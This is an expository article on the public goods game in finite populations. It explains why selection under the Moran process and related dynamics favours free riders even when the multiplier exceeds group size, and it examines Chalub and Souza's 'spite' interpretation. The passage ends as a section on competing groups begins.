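# The public goods game in small populations: why selection can favour a strategy that is not a Nash equilibrium, and where spite comes in

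## The game, the Nash equilibrium and selection in a small population

Economists and biologists use the public goods game to model collective effort. Each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pot. The pot then grows by some factor, and every member receives an equal share, including those who paid nothing. Villagers who maintain a shared irrigation channel are in roughly this position, because the water also reaches the fields of those who did not help dig.

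Classical game theory predicts how individuals will behave in such a game by assuming that they reason about which choice will give them the highest payoff. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, doesn't need that assumption. Each individual has a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a review by Traulsen and Hauert (2008), describes two ways this can happen. Either strategies are genetic and successful individuals leave more offspring, or people imitate those who do well.

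Nash equilibrium analysis and models of selection mostly agree in very large populations. In small ones, selection can favour a strategy that is not a Nash equilibrium, that is, roughly, a strategy that a player seeking the highest payoff would abandon. Chalub and Souza (2016), in *On the Stochastic Evolution of Finite Populations*, use the public goods game as their example. They regard the outcome as spite, the biologist W. D. Hamilton's term for behaviour that harms both others and oneself. Judging either claim requires the exact rules of the game and a model of selection in a small population.

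### The rules and the payoffs

All N individuals in a population play together in one game, so the group is the whole population. Each player either pays one unit into the pot or keeps it. Players who pay are contributors and those who do not are free riders (many papers call them cooperators and defectors). The pot grows by a factor r, the multiplier, and all N players split it equally.

What a player earns depends on how many of the others pay. Call that number k. If the player contributes as well, there are k + 1 units in the pot before it grows, and the player's payoff is

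(k + 1)r/N − 1.

If the player free rides, there are only k units in the pot but no cost to subtract, and the payoff is

kr/N.

Suppose there are ten players, the multiplier is 3 and five players contribute one unit each. The five units become fifteen, and everyone receives 1.5. The free riders keep all of that, while the contributors are left with 0.5 after subtracting their contribution. Free riders always earn exactly one unit more than contributors, because everyone gets the same share and only the contributors have given up a unit. If one of the five contributors keeps the unit instead, the remaining four units become twelve and everyone receives 1.2. Switching raises that player's payoff by 0.7 and lowers the payoff of each of the other nine by 0.3.

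If everybody contributes, each player earns r − 1, and if nobody does, each earns zero. The group therefore gains from contributions whenever r is above 1.

Laboratory versions of the game use money. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* describes an experiment in which four people each received 20 tokens and the experimenters multiplied contributions to a common project by 1.6. Each contributed token returned 0.4 money units to its contributor. If all four contributed everything, each would earn 32 money units, and if nobody contributed, each would earn 20. A single free rider among three full contributors would earn 44.

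### Payoff maximisation, dominance and the Nash equilibrium

A payoff-maximising player picks the action that earns them the most and gives no weight to what anyone else earns. Game theorists usually call such a player rational, but this doesn't imply that the player is wise or that the choice is good for the group.

The smallest public goods game has two players. With r = 1.5, the payoffs to one of them are these:

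| | The other contributes | The other free rides |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Free ride | 0.75 | 0 |

Free riding earns more in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that pays its player at least as much as any other, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two free riders are at a Nash equilibrium because either would earn −0.25 instead of 0 by contributing alone. Two contributors are not, since either could earn 0.75 instead of 0.5 by keeping the unit. Two free riders would both earn more if both contributed, but the definition only rules out gains that one player could make alone.

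Dominance is a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters who cooperate might earn 2 each, a hunter who goes alone loses 1, and a player who stays out earns nothing either way. Cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates, so neither choice is dominant. The game has two equilibria, both hunting and both staying out, and a rational player would have to guess which one the other expects.

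In the public goods game, switching from free riding to contributing changes a player's own payoff by r/N − 1, however many others contribute, because k cancels when one payoff formula is subtracted from the other. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, call games with this property additive, and older papers call the property "equal gains from switching". A rational player therefore needs to know only how r compares with N. In the table, r is 1.5 and N is 2, so a player who contributes one unit gets 0.75 back and is 0.25 worse off.

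### A population of fixed size

In a population of ten, a strategy can die out through bad luck alone, so a model of selection in a small population has to include chance. The usual choice is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran devised for population genetics. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues adapted it to games in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (2004).

At each time step, the individuals play the game, and each individual's payoff determines its reproductive weight, which is a positive number. One individual then reproduces, chosen with probability equal to its share of the total weight. Traulsen and Hauert suggest picturing a roulette wheel on which the width of each individual's field is proportional to its weight. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and replaces an individual drawn at random, with equal chances for all, so the population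 stays at N. The weights may differ at the next step because the mix of strategies may have changed.

Chalub and Souza describe the process in the other order, with a death followed by a replacement, and arrive at the same probabilities. If the model is about imitation, the individual who "dies" is a person who drops one strategy and copies another's. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) observe in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that this reading is odd, because the person must accept the copied strategy without considering whether it would be an improvement. Unlike an offspring, which cannot choose its parents, a person can decline to imitate.

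Suppose nine individuals have a weight of 1 and a single mutant has 1.1. The mutant reproduces with probability 1.1/10.1, and its offspring displaces one of the nine with probability 9/10, so the chance that the mutants become two is about 9.8%. The chance that one of the nine reproduces and its offspring displaces the mutant is about 8.9%. In the remaining 81% of cases nothing changes. A weight 10% larger therefore gives the mutant only a slight advantage at any one step. For this reason, Chalub and Souza insist on separating reproductive weight from fitness in the biologist's sense, the expected number of descendants. In the Moran process the two are equal only when all weights are equal, although the type with the larger weight always has the larger fitness.

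### Fixation

Without mutation, a strategy that has disappeared cannot come back, so the process stops once everyone has the same strategy. In a finite population this always happens eventually, and biologists say that the strategy has reached fixation. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that everyone ends up with it, starting from a given number of holders, usually one.

If all weights are equal, each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population, so a single mutant takes over with probability 1/N. This is the neutral benchmark. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring calculate that a neutral takeover, when it happens, takes N(N − 1) steps on average, or ninety steps for ten individuals.

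For unequal weights, let there be two strategies, A and B, and let j be the number of individuals with A. At each step j goes up by one, down by one or stays where it is. (A model of this kind is a birth-death process.) Write g(j) for the probability of a step down divided by the probability of a step up. The probability that a single A takes over a population of B is then

1 / [1 + g(1) + g(1)g(2) + … + g(1)g(2)···g(N − 1)].

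The formula comes from the chance of eventual success at each point in the chain. That chance is 0 with no A individuals and 1 with N of them. In between, the chance at j equals the average of the chances one step later. It follows that the increase in the chance from j to j + 1 is g(j) times the increase from j − 1 to j. All N increases are therefore multiples of the first, which is the probability we want. Since the increases add up to 1, the first equals 1 divided by the sum of the multipliers.

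In the Moran process, the head counts in g(j) cancel, leaving the weight of a B individual divided by the weight of an A individual when there are j A individuals. Every term in the sum is a product of such ratios. If the ratios are all 1, the sum is N and the probability that A takes over is 1/N. If B has the larger weight at every stage, each product is greater than 1, the sum exceeds N, and A takes over less often than a neutral mutant would. The mutant with weight 1.1 among nine others takes over with a probability of about 14.8%, compared with 10% for a neutral mutant. A mutant with weight 0.9 takes over about 5.9% of the time, so selection in a small population makes an inferior strategy less likely to take over but does not rule it out.

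### From payoff to reproductive weight

Payoffs still have to be converted into weights. Chalub and Souza use the payoff itself in their example, but a negative payoff could then give a negative probability. The common remedy is to mix the payoff with a background value of 1, so that the weight is 1 − w + w × payoff. The number w, between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 the game has no effect on the weights, and at w = 1 the weight is the payoff.

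Even this fails if w is too large. In the two-player game above, a lone contributor earns −0.25 and has weight 1 − 1.25w, which is positive only when w is below 0.8. The alternative is an exponential weight, e^(w × payoff), which is positive for every payoff and w.

A payoff gain that everybody shares weakens selection under the linear rule but does not affect it under the exponential rule. Take two individuals with payoffs of 1 and 2, and let w be 0.5. The linear rule gives them weights of 1 and 1.5, so the richer one is 50% more likely to reproduce. If both payoffs rise by ten, the weights become 6 and 6.5, and the advantage shrinks to about 8%. Under the exponential rule the richer individual is about 65% more likely to reproduce in both cases, because only the difference between the payoffs counts.

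Much of the literature avoids the issue by assuming weak selection, a value of w so small that only effects proportional to w matter. The two rules then give identical results, and Traulsen and Hauert report the same fixation probability for many other processes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, defend the assumption by arguing that any one game usually contributes little to whether someone changes strategy. That is plausible for a minor game, but less so for one on which survival depends. Combining weak selection with a very large population also causes a problem, because the result of the comparison with 1/N can depend on which limit one takes first, according to *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016).

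Weak selection does make the mathematics readable. Let d(j) be the payoff of an A individual minus that of a B individual when there are j of type A. The fixation probability of a single A is then approximately

1/N + (w/N²) × [(N − 1)d(1) + (N − 2)d(2) + … + d(N − 1)].

The difference in payoff counts N − 1 times when the mutant is alone and only once when a single opponent remains. This is because a mutant strategy can die out while it is still rare, before it benefits from any later advantage.

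### Better than neutral, or better than the rival

One test of whether selection favours a strategy A is whether a single A takes over a population of B with a probability above 1/N, the probability for a neutral mutant. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) use this test in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* when they write that selection favours A replacing B. Another test is whether a single A takes over a population of B more often than a single B takes over a population of A. The product of the same g(j), from g(1) to g(N − 1), is B's fixation probability divided by A's. Early and late stages of the contest count equally in this product.

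The tests can disagree. Taylor and colleagues consider a game in which an A individual earns 2.9 against another A and 1.8 against a B, while a B individual earns 2.2 against an A and 2 against another B. Each strategy does better than the other once it is common. With six individuals who all play one another, and with payoffs as weights, the formula gives a fixation probability of 0.162 for A and 0.129 for B. Both are below the neutral value of 0.167. Selection therefore opposes each strategy as a newcomer, but A replaces B more easily than B replaces A.

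Papers also differ in what they mean by "favoured". Wang and colleagues call a strategy "favored by natural selection" if it is more abundant over the long run than it would be by chance alone. With two strategies and very rare mutations, A's long-run share is its fixation probability divided by the sum of the two strategies' fixation probabilities, so this criterion amounts to comparing A's fixation probability with its rival's. In the game with six individuals, A's share is about 56%, so A is favoured in the sense of Wang and colleagues, although it is opposed in the sense of Nowak and colleagues.

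This conflict does not arise if one strategy has the larger weight at every stage, from one holder to all but one. All the ratios then lie on the same side of 1, and the strategy with the larger weight does better than both the neutral benchmark and its rival.

### Two comparisons

In the earlier game with ten players, a multiplier of 3 and five contributors, each contributor earns 0.5 and each free rider earns 1.5. A contributor who kept the unit instead would earn 1.2.

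To check whether the group is at a Nash equilibrium, we compare 0.5 with 1.2, a payoff that the player could have had but did not receive. The 1.2 does not affect whether contributors spread, because the fixation formula contains only the weights of contributors and free riders in the same population, so the relevant comparison is between 0.5 and 1.5. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster and colleagues use this difference to classify processes. They call a process extrinsic if individuals change strategy by looking at what others earn, as in the Moran process, and intrinsic if they look at their own payoff and what it might have been.

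In this example contributing loses both comparisons, by 0.7 and by 1, but the distinction matters because the two margins depend on different things. A contributor earns 1 − r/N less than they would by free riding, an amount that depends on the multiplier and the number of players, but always earns one unit less than the free riders. Taylor and colleagues, who credit the point to a 1988 paper by Mark Schaffer, note that in a finite population the strategy with the highest absolute payoff need not have the highest payoff relative to the others. Can contributing win one of these comparisons while losing the other, and if so, which way does a small population go?

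## Contributing pays above r = N, yet free riders still take over

If the multiplier is larger than the number of players, a player earns more by contributing than by keeping the unit, but still earns less than the free riders. With the same ten players and five contributors, raising the multiplier from 3 to 15 turns the five units into 75, so everyone receives 7.5. Contributors earn 6.5 after subtracting the unit they put in, and free riders earn 7.5. A contributor who kept the unit would shrink the pot to 60 and earn only 6. A rational player in this group therefore contributes, but selection favours the free riders because they earn more than the contributors.

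### Where the rational choice changes

Contributing one unit changes a player's own payoff by r/N − 1. If r is below N, this change is negative, so free riding is dominant and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. If r is above N, the change is positive, so contributing is dominant and the only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to contribute. If r = N, a contributor gets back exactly what they put in. No player can then gain by switching, so every combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium (all sixteen in a group of four).

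Traulsen and Hauert give the same threshold. They let a contribution cost any amount c instead of one unit, which only rescales the payoffs.

This condition is demanding. In the laboratory game with four people, the experimenters would have had to multiply contributions by more than 4 instead of 1.6. In the irrigation example, a villager would have to gain more from a day's digging than they give up by doing it, even if nobody else turned up. What is best for the individual is then also best for the group, and Wang and Su (2026) remark in *Public goods games on any population structure* that the situation may no longer be a social dilemma.

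Chalub and Souza point out that r provides a natural scale for population size in this game. A population is small if it has fewer than r members and large if it has more.

### Why the lead stays at one unit

Suppose that there are four players and the multiplier is 6. What a player earns depends on how many of the other three contribute:

| | None of the others contributes | One does | Two do | All three do |
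|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Free ride | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Contributing earns 0.5 more than free riding in every column, but a contributor and a free rider in the same population are never in the same column. If three of the four players contribute, each contributor has two contributors among the others and earns 3.5, while the free rider has three and earns 4.5. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, recommend making two kinds of comparison in such tables. Comparing the two entries in a column shows which choice is dominant. Comparing a contributor's entry with the free rider's entry one column to the right shows who earns more when both are in the same population. The free rider earns one unit more in all three comparisons of this second kind.

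A free rider gets ahead by losing less than the other players. When all four players contribute, each earns 5. If one of them withholds the unit, the pot falls from 24 to 18 and each share from 6 to 4.5. The free rider then earns 4.5, which is 0.5 less than before, while each of the others earns 3.5, which is 1.5 less.

Withholding a unit lowers each other player's payoff by r/N and changes the free rider's own payoff by 1 − r/N, so the free rider always gains 1 relative to each of the others.

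Fletcher and Doebeli (2008) split each payoff into what a player receives from their own behaviour and what they receive from the behaviour of others. A contributor in the example nets 0.5 from their own unit. A free rider nets nothing from their own behaviour but has one more contributor among the others, which is worth 1.5. The contributor therefore ends up 1 behind, and a larger r doesn't narrow the gap because it raises both amounts equally.

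The following table repeats the four-player calculation below, at and above the threshold. In each row three players contribute and one withholds.

| Multiplier | Each player's payoff if all contribute | The one who withholds | Each of the other three | Change for the one who withholds | Lead over the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
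| 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The fifth column changes sign at r = N, while the last column stays constant. A payoff-maximising player's choice depends only on the fifth column and selection depends only on the last, so the rational choice changes at r = N but the strategy that selection favours does not.

### How often a single free rider takes over

Free riders' one-unit lead means selection always favours them, but a single free rider can still die out by chance. With exponential weights, a free rider's weight is e^w times a contributor's, where w is the intensity of selection. This ratio doesn't depend on r or on the number of free riders. At w = 0.5 it is about 1.65, so whenever the number of free riders changes, it rises with probability 1.65/2.65, or 62%, and falls with probability 38%.

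In the fixation formula, every g(j) for the free riders equals e^(−w). The sum 1 + e^(−w) + e^(−2w) + … is then a geometric series, and the probability that a single free rider takes over becomes

(1 − e^(−w)) / (1 − e^(−Nw)).

With N = 4 and w = 0.5, a single free rider among contributors takes over with a probability of 0.393/0.865, or about 0.455. For a single contributor among free riders, the sign of w changes, which gives 0.649/6.389, or about 0.102. A neutral mutant would take over with a probability of 0.25. If two of the four players start as free riders, free riding takes over with a probability of 0.73.

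The formula does not include the multiplier r, so a free rider has the same 45.5% chance at r = 3, where free riding is the rational choice, as at r = 6, where contributing is.

Traulsen and Hauert give this formula for any game in which the payoff difference between the two strategies is constant. They and *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* both observe that it also describes a mutant whose advantage does not depend on how common it is. So a free rider at w = 0.5 does as well as a mutant that is always 65% more likely to reproduce than each of its rivals. The free rider ruins the common pot as it spreads, but this does not change its prospects.

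A contributor's fixation probability divided by a free rider's, which *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) calls the relative fixation probability, is e^(−(N−1)w), or 0.22 in the example. If mutations are very rare, a population of four would spend about 82% of the time with nobody contributing and about 18% with everybody contributing.

Larger groups are worse for contributors if w stays the same. Among ten players, a single free rider takes over with probability about 0.40 and a single contributor with probability about 0.004, compared with 0.1 for a neutral mutant. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* compares the formula with simulations of 20 individuals and finds that cooperators with a constant payoff deficit have a reasonable chance of taking over only when selection is very weak.

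As free riders replace contributors, everyone's payoff falls. At r = 6, the four players earn 20 units in total if all contribute, then 15, 10, 5 and 0 as the contributors are replaced one by one. A free rider's payoff falls from 4.5 to 3, then 1.5, then 0, because each replacement removes the 1.5 units that every other player received from that person's contribution. This does not slow the spread of free riding, because a free rider always earns one unit more than a contributor in the same group.

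### When the payoff itself is the weight

Chalub and Souza use the payoff as the reproductive weight, and then r does matter. The smallest case has two players, one of each type. The free rider earns r/2 and the contributor r/2 − 1. The first change in the population ends the contest, because one type then holds both places. Each individual is equally likely to die, so the free rider wins with a probability equal to its share of the total weight:

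(r/2) / (r − 1).

At r = 3, the free rider earns 1.5 and the contributor earns 0.5, and the free rider takes over with probability 3/4. At r = 10, they earn 5 and 4, and the probability is 5/9. As r grows, the probability approaches the neutral value of 1/2 but always stays above it.

The same thing happens with four players. In a population with j contributors, a contributor's weight divided by a free rider's is 1 − N/(jr). This is always below 1 and gets closer to 1 as r increases. The fixation probabilities compare as follows:

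| Four players | A single free rider takes over | A single contributor takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, w = 0.5, any r | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Payoff as weight, r = 6 | 0.405 | 0.070 |
| Payoff as weight, r = 60 | 0.263 | 0.232 |
| Neutral | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under this rule, a larger multiplier makes the free rider's lead matter less, as does any gain that everybody shares. At r = 60, a lone free rider earns 45 and the three contributors earn 44 each, a difference that hardly affects who reproduces. The free rider would have earned 59 by contributing. Selection for free riding therefore weakens as the player loses more by it.

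The two rules agree under weak selection, and *Universality of weak selection* (2010) explains why they differ when selection is stronger. The term proportional to w in the fixation probability depends only on payoff differences, but the next term, proportional to w², generally also depends on the payoffs themselves. For this game, the first term raises a single free rider's fixation probability above that of a neutral mutant by about w(N − 1)/(2N), which does not depend on r.

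The better rule depends on the application. If payoffs are food and offspring are proportional to food, 45 against 44 is a small advantage, so the dilution matters. If people copy whoever did best in the last round, neither the margin nor r matters much.

Payoffs can serve as reproductive weights in this game only when r is above N, where contributing is rational. When r is N or less, a lone contributor's payoff is negative or zero, but Chalub and Souza require both types to have some chance of reproducing while both are present. Their statement that free riders have the advantage "for any value of r" is correct about the payoffs, but calculating a fixation probability in that range requires a background payoff or exponential weights.

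### Other rules of reproduction and imitation

The free riders' advantage does not depend on the details of the Moran process. Without mutation, the population ends up with either N free riders or none, so the expected final number of free riders is N times their fixation probability. If the expected number rises at every step while both types are present, the expected final number exceeds the starting number. The fixation probability of a single free rider is then above 1/N.

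In the Moran process, the expected change in the number of free riders in one step is the chance that the newcomer is a free rider minus the chance that the individual who dies is one. With four players, r = 6 and payoffs as weights, a single free rider has 4.5 of the total weight of 15, which gives it a 30% chance of being the parent and a 25% chance of dying. The expected number of free riders rises from 1 to 1.05. In the Wright–Fisher process, another standard model in population genetics, a whole new generation replaces the old one, and each newcomer has a 30% chance of descending from the free rider. The expected number then rises from 1 to 1.2. In both processes, free riders increase on average whenever each has a larger weight than each contributor, and their one-unit payoff lead guarantees this in every mixed population at every r.

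The result also holds for imitation. In one of the models that Traulsen and Hauert review, a randomly chosen person copies the strategy of another randomly chosen person with a probability that rises with the payoff difference. Unlike in the Moran process, people can decline to imitate, and they sometimes copy someone who did worse. With the S-shaped probability function that Traulsen and Hauert take from physics, the ratio of steps down to steps up is again e^(−w), so the fixation probabilities are still 0.455 and 0.102. As w grows, only the order of the payoffs matters, and a single free rider takes over with near certainty.

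Wang and Su reach the same conclusion using networks in which each individual organises a public goods game with its neighbours. They calculate how large r must be for weak selection to favour contributing. Among all 12,111 possible networks of three to eight individuals, some value of r is large enough in every network except those in which everybody is connected to everybody else. In such a network, every neighbourhood is the whole population, so the individuals are playing the game described above several times. The result holds under all three updating rules they examine. Wang and Su explain that contributing fails in fully connected networks even when r exceeds N because the individuals lack the intelligence to perceive the net benefit of a contribution. The individuals only compare payoffs with their neighbours, and a free rider always earns more than a contributor.

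This is useful support because Wang and Su were looking for the conditions under which contributing spreads, and the fully connected network is their exception.

### What Chalub and Souza claim

Chalub and Souza use the game to show how different a small population can be from a large one. They had shown earlier that, in a large population under weak selection, the Nash equilibrium strategy has the highest fixation probability. From the free riders' one-unit payoff lead, they infer that any dynamics that equates reproductive weight with payoff favours the fixation of free riders. When r exceeds N, evolution therefore leads to "a population of non-rational individuals", which is not a Nash equilibrium.

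The derivation is correct, but two of the formulations need care. One is the claim that evolution "will result" in such a population, because the outcome in a small population is a matter of probability. With four players, r = 6 and payoffs as weights, a single contributor takes over a population of free riders 7% of the time, and an evenly split population ends with full contribution 28% of the time. At r = 60, free riders take over an evenly split population only 52% of the time. The 2025 paper more carefully describes this as the most likely outcome.

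According to Chalub and Souza, the most likely result of evolution is non-rational behaviour if the population is smaller than r, and "the other way round" if it is larger. Free riders win in both cases, though the wording could suggest that contributors win in one of them. A rational player would free ride only if the population is larger than r.

The 2017 example closes with the other formulation, that "individuals maximize their fixation probability minimizing their pay-off". Whether this is true depends on what one compares the payoff with.

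It is true of the player's own alternative. When r is above N, free riding pays less than contributing whatever the others do, and with only two options the lower one is the minimum. It is also true of the end state. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 0, and no player in this game can earn less than that when r is above N, because even a single contribution leaves everybody, the contributor included, with a positive payoff. (Below N this is different, since a lone contributor earns less than 0.)

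Free riders have the highest payoff in the population at every stage of the takeover, and that is why they spread. Suppose a player in the group of four contributes like everyone else and then burns half a unit. This player ends up with 4.5, the same as a free rider would have earned. But the other three still have 5, so the burner has the lowest payoff in the group and this strategy will probably die out. A free rider's payoff also falls to 4.5, but the others' payoffs fall further, so the free rider has the highest payoff in the group.

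If each player's chance of being the next parent is proportional to its payoff, a player who withholds while the other three contribute lowers its payoff from 5 to 4.5 but raises its chance from 25% to 30%. More generally, a free rider's chance is never below 1/N and a contributor's is never above it, whatever the others do and whatever r is. If the players wanted to be the next parent instead of earning as much as possible, free riding would be the dominant strategy at every r. Chalub and Souza call the example Hamiltonian spite, but whether the free rider loses by withholding depends on whether one measures its payoff or its chance of reproducing.

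The same ambiguity affects "weak altruism", an older term for the case in which r exceeds N. Biologists distinguish it from strong altruism, and *The role of the ecological scaffold* traces both terms to Wilson. It defines altruism as strong if a non-altruist would lose fitness by becoming an altruist, and as weak otherwise. Altruism can be weak only if the altruist shares in the benefit, as a contributor to a common pot does. If "fitness" means payoff, contributing is strong altruism when r is below N and weak altruism when r is N or more.

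*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes weak altruists as having lower relative fitness than the defectors in their group but higher absolute fitness than they would have had if they had been selfish. A contributor's payoff fits this description when r exceeds N. But if the whole population is one group of constant size, contributing cannot increase its number of offspring, because the number of places is fixed and the contributor's higher payoff comes with a smaller share of them. The higher payoff can lead to additional offspring only if the contributor's group can grow at the expense of other groups.

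## When contributing spreads: larger populations, several groups and other ways of learning

A free rider earns more than the contributors in its own group, whatever the multiplier, but not necessarily more than contributors in other groups. So far the whole population has been one group, so the N individuals who share the pot also compete with each other for a place in the next generation. Contributors can do better if some of their competitors play in other groups, if the population can grow and shrink, or if people learn from their own payoffs instead of copying whoever earns more.

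### Groups drawn at random from a larger population

Suppose only n of the N individuals, drawn at random, play each game. These n players share the pot, so each unit returns r/n to its contributor, and contributing is dominant when r is greater than n. Whether contributing also spreads depends on each type's average payoff over all the groups it could end up in.

Let X be the number of contributors in the population. A contributor draws its n − 1 co-players from N − 1 others, of whom X − 1 contribute, because it cannot be its own co-player. A free rider draws from N − 1 others of whom X contribute. Their average payoffs are

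contributor: (r/n) × [1 + (n − 1)(X − 1)/(N − 1)] − 1

free rider: (r/n) × (n − 1)X/(N − 1).

X cancels when we subtract one from the other, and the contributor's lead is

r(N − n)/[n(N − 1)] − 1.

This is positive when r is above n(N − 1)/(N − n). If n equals N, the first term vanishes and free riders again lead by one unit. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) derives fixation probabilities under weak selection that lead to the same condition when the multiplier is constant.

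For groups of five, the threshold falls quickly as the population grows:

| Population size N | Selection favours contributing when r is above | Contributing is dominant but selection favours free riding when r is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no value | above 5 |
| 6 | 25 | between 5 and 25 |
| 10 | 9 | between 5 and 9 |
| 20 | 6.33 | between 5 and 6.33 |
| 100 | 5.21 | between 5 and 5.21 |
| Very large | 5 | never |

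If groups of five are drawn from a population of six, so that one individual sits out each game, selection favours contributors only when the multiplier exceeds 25. For groups of n in a population of N, the threshold exceeds n by n(n − 1)/(N − n), which is 20/(N − 5) for groups of five. The range of multipliers at which contributing is rational but selection favours defectors therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

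In a population of ten with groups of five and a multiplier of 7, a player gains 0.4 by contributing, whatever the other four in the group do, but free riders earn 0.22 more than contributors on average. This difference doesn't depend on X, so the fixation formula for a constant payoff difference still applies, with 0.22 in place of 1. With exponential weights and w = 0.5, a single free rider takes over with a probability of about 15.7% and a single contributor with a probability of about 5.8%, compared with 10% for a neutral mutant. At r = 12, the probabilities are 18.9% for a single contributor and 4.2% for a single free rider.

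Contributing spreads when a contributed unit raises its owner's payoff by more than it raises the payoff of each other individual on average. The owner's payoff changes by r/n − 1. Another individual gains r/n if it is in the same group, which has probability (n − 1)/(N − 1). At r = 7, n = 5 and N = 10, the owner gains 0.4 and each of the others gains 0.62 on average, so contributing helps competitors more than the contributor. In a very large population, a given competitor is almost never in the same group, so the average gain to others approaches zero and the condition reduces to r/n > 1, which is also the condition for a rational player to contribute.

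Solving the same inequality for N shows that selection favours contributors only when N is above n(r − 1)/(r − n). With groups of five and r = 6, this threshold is 25, so selection works against contributors in a population of 24 and favours them in one of 26. At r = 5.1 the threshold is 205, and at r = 50 a population of six is already large enough. What counts as a small population therefore depends on how far the multiplier exceeds the group size.

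Hauert and McAvoy also let the multiplier vary with the number of contributors, from r₁ when one person contributes to rₙ when the whole group does. The two tests of what selection favours can then give different results. A single contributor takes over more often than a single free rider if rₙ is above n(N − 1)/(N − n), whatever the value of r₁. For a single contributor to take over more often than a neutral mutant would, (2rₙ + r₁)/3 must exceed the same number. A low r₁ makes this second test harder to pass because a new strategy has to survive while it is rare.

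### Partners and competitors

Population size matters only because it determines how often competitors meet in the same game. The replicator equation, the standard model for very large populations, is usually derived by assuming that individuals draw their partners at random and never play against the individual they are competing with. In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, Hauert and Miękisz (2018) alter the sampling so that competitors always play each other. This changes the dynamics, sometimes qualitatively. They conclude that cooperators must avoid both exploitation by defectors and interaction with their own competitors.

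Suppose, for example, that a million people play the public goods game in new groups of five every day, and that at the end of the day each person looks at one other member of the group and copies that member's strategy if it earned more. The free riders in any mixed group have earned more, so contributors switch and free riders don't, and free riding spreads at r = 6 just as it does at r = 3. Although the population is large, each person competes only with people who have shared the same pot. If they compared themselves with strangers from other groups instead, contributing would spread at r = 6.

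### The theorem for large populations

Chalub and Souza's claim that small populations differ from large ones rests on a theorem about large populations. Roughly, in a large population, a strategy that never earns less than any other, whatever the mix of strategies, has a fixation probability at least as high as that of a neutral strategy that starts with the same share. They proved this for two strategies in the Moran process in *From discrete to continuous evolution models* (2008), and extended it to any number of strategies in the Wright–Fisher process in *The frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (2011).

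The theorem assumes a form of weak selection in which the effect of payoffs on reproductive weights shrinks as the population grows, in the central case in proportion to 1/N. A payoff lead of 0.2 would then raise an individual's weight by 0.2% in a population of 100 and by 0.02% in a population of 1,000. Because chance also matters less in larger populations, neither selection nor chance dominates as N goes to infinity.

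In this limit the sum in the fixation formula becomes an integral. Let x be the share of individuals with strategy A, and let D(x) be A's payoff lead over B, added up (integrated) from share 0 to share x. Apart from a constant that sets the strength of selection, the probability that A takes over from a starting share x is

(area under e^(−D) from 0 to x) / (area under e^(−D) from 0 to 1).

If A never earns less than B, D never falls as x grows, so e^(−D) never rises. The curve's average height up to x is therefore at least its average height over the whole range. The ratio of the areas is then at least x, the probability for a neutral strategy.

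There is no such formula for three or more strategies. Chalub and Souza start from the two-strategy case and add one strategy at a time, using a property of the differential equation that governs fixation, and they write in their 2025 paper that they know of no simpler proof. But if A's weight is at least as large as everyone else's in every state of the population, the argument about expected numbers used above for the Moran and Wright–Fisher processes is enough to show that A takes over with a probability at least equal to its starting share. This holds for small and large populations, and for weak and strong selection.

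The large population is needed for an earlier step, from game theory to reproductive weights. Dominance compares two payoffs available to one player, whereas selection compares the payoffs of two different individuals. In a large population these comparisons give the same answer, because one player's switch hardly changes the mix that everybody faces. With groups of n, they differ by (r/n) × (n − 1)/(N − 1), which is what a free rider gains from having one more contributor among its potential partners. The difference goes to zero as the population size N grows with n and r fixed.

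If the whole population plays together, the difference is r/N. With r fixed, it also goes to zero as N grows, but by then N has passed r and contributing is no longer dominant. If r stays above N, the difference is always more than one unit, and the comparisons never converge. The theorem therefore doesn't show that contributors have an advantage in the original game at any population size. In a population much larger than r, it confirms that free riders, who are then playing the Nash equilibrium strategy, have the advantage.

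Chalub and Souza state the result for "the Nash-equilibrium strategy", but their proofs require dominance. In the earlier stag hunt, everyone hunting is a Nash equilibrium, but a rare hunter in a large population of people who stay out almost always hunts alone and loses 1. Since two hunters earn 2 each, hunters break even when their share reaches one third. By the one-third law, which Nowak and colleagues found, a single mutant in a game of this type is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a large population under weak selection if its break-even share is below one third. The hunter's break-even share is exactly one third. If a lone hunter lost 2 instead of 1, the break-even share would be one half, and a single hunter would take over less often than a neutral mutant, although everyone hunting would still be an equilibrium. Hauert and McAvoy show that the one-third law extends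 to public goods games in groups.

Even when the theorem applies, "no lower than neutral" may mean only slightly higher. With groups of five in a very large population and r = 6, contributors lead by 0.2. If this lead changes weights in proportion to 1/N, an evenly split population ends with full contribution about 52.5% of the time. At the other extreme, where selection completely outweighs chance, Chalub and Souza's 2008 paper shows that a strategy that always earns more is certain to take over from any positive share.

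### Several groups that compete with one another

When groups form at random, some competitors do not share the same pot. The same is true when the population consists of fixed groups whose members compete across groups. Suppose there are two groups of four with r = 6, and the first has three contributors and the second has one.

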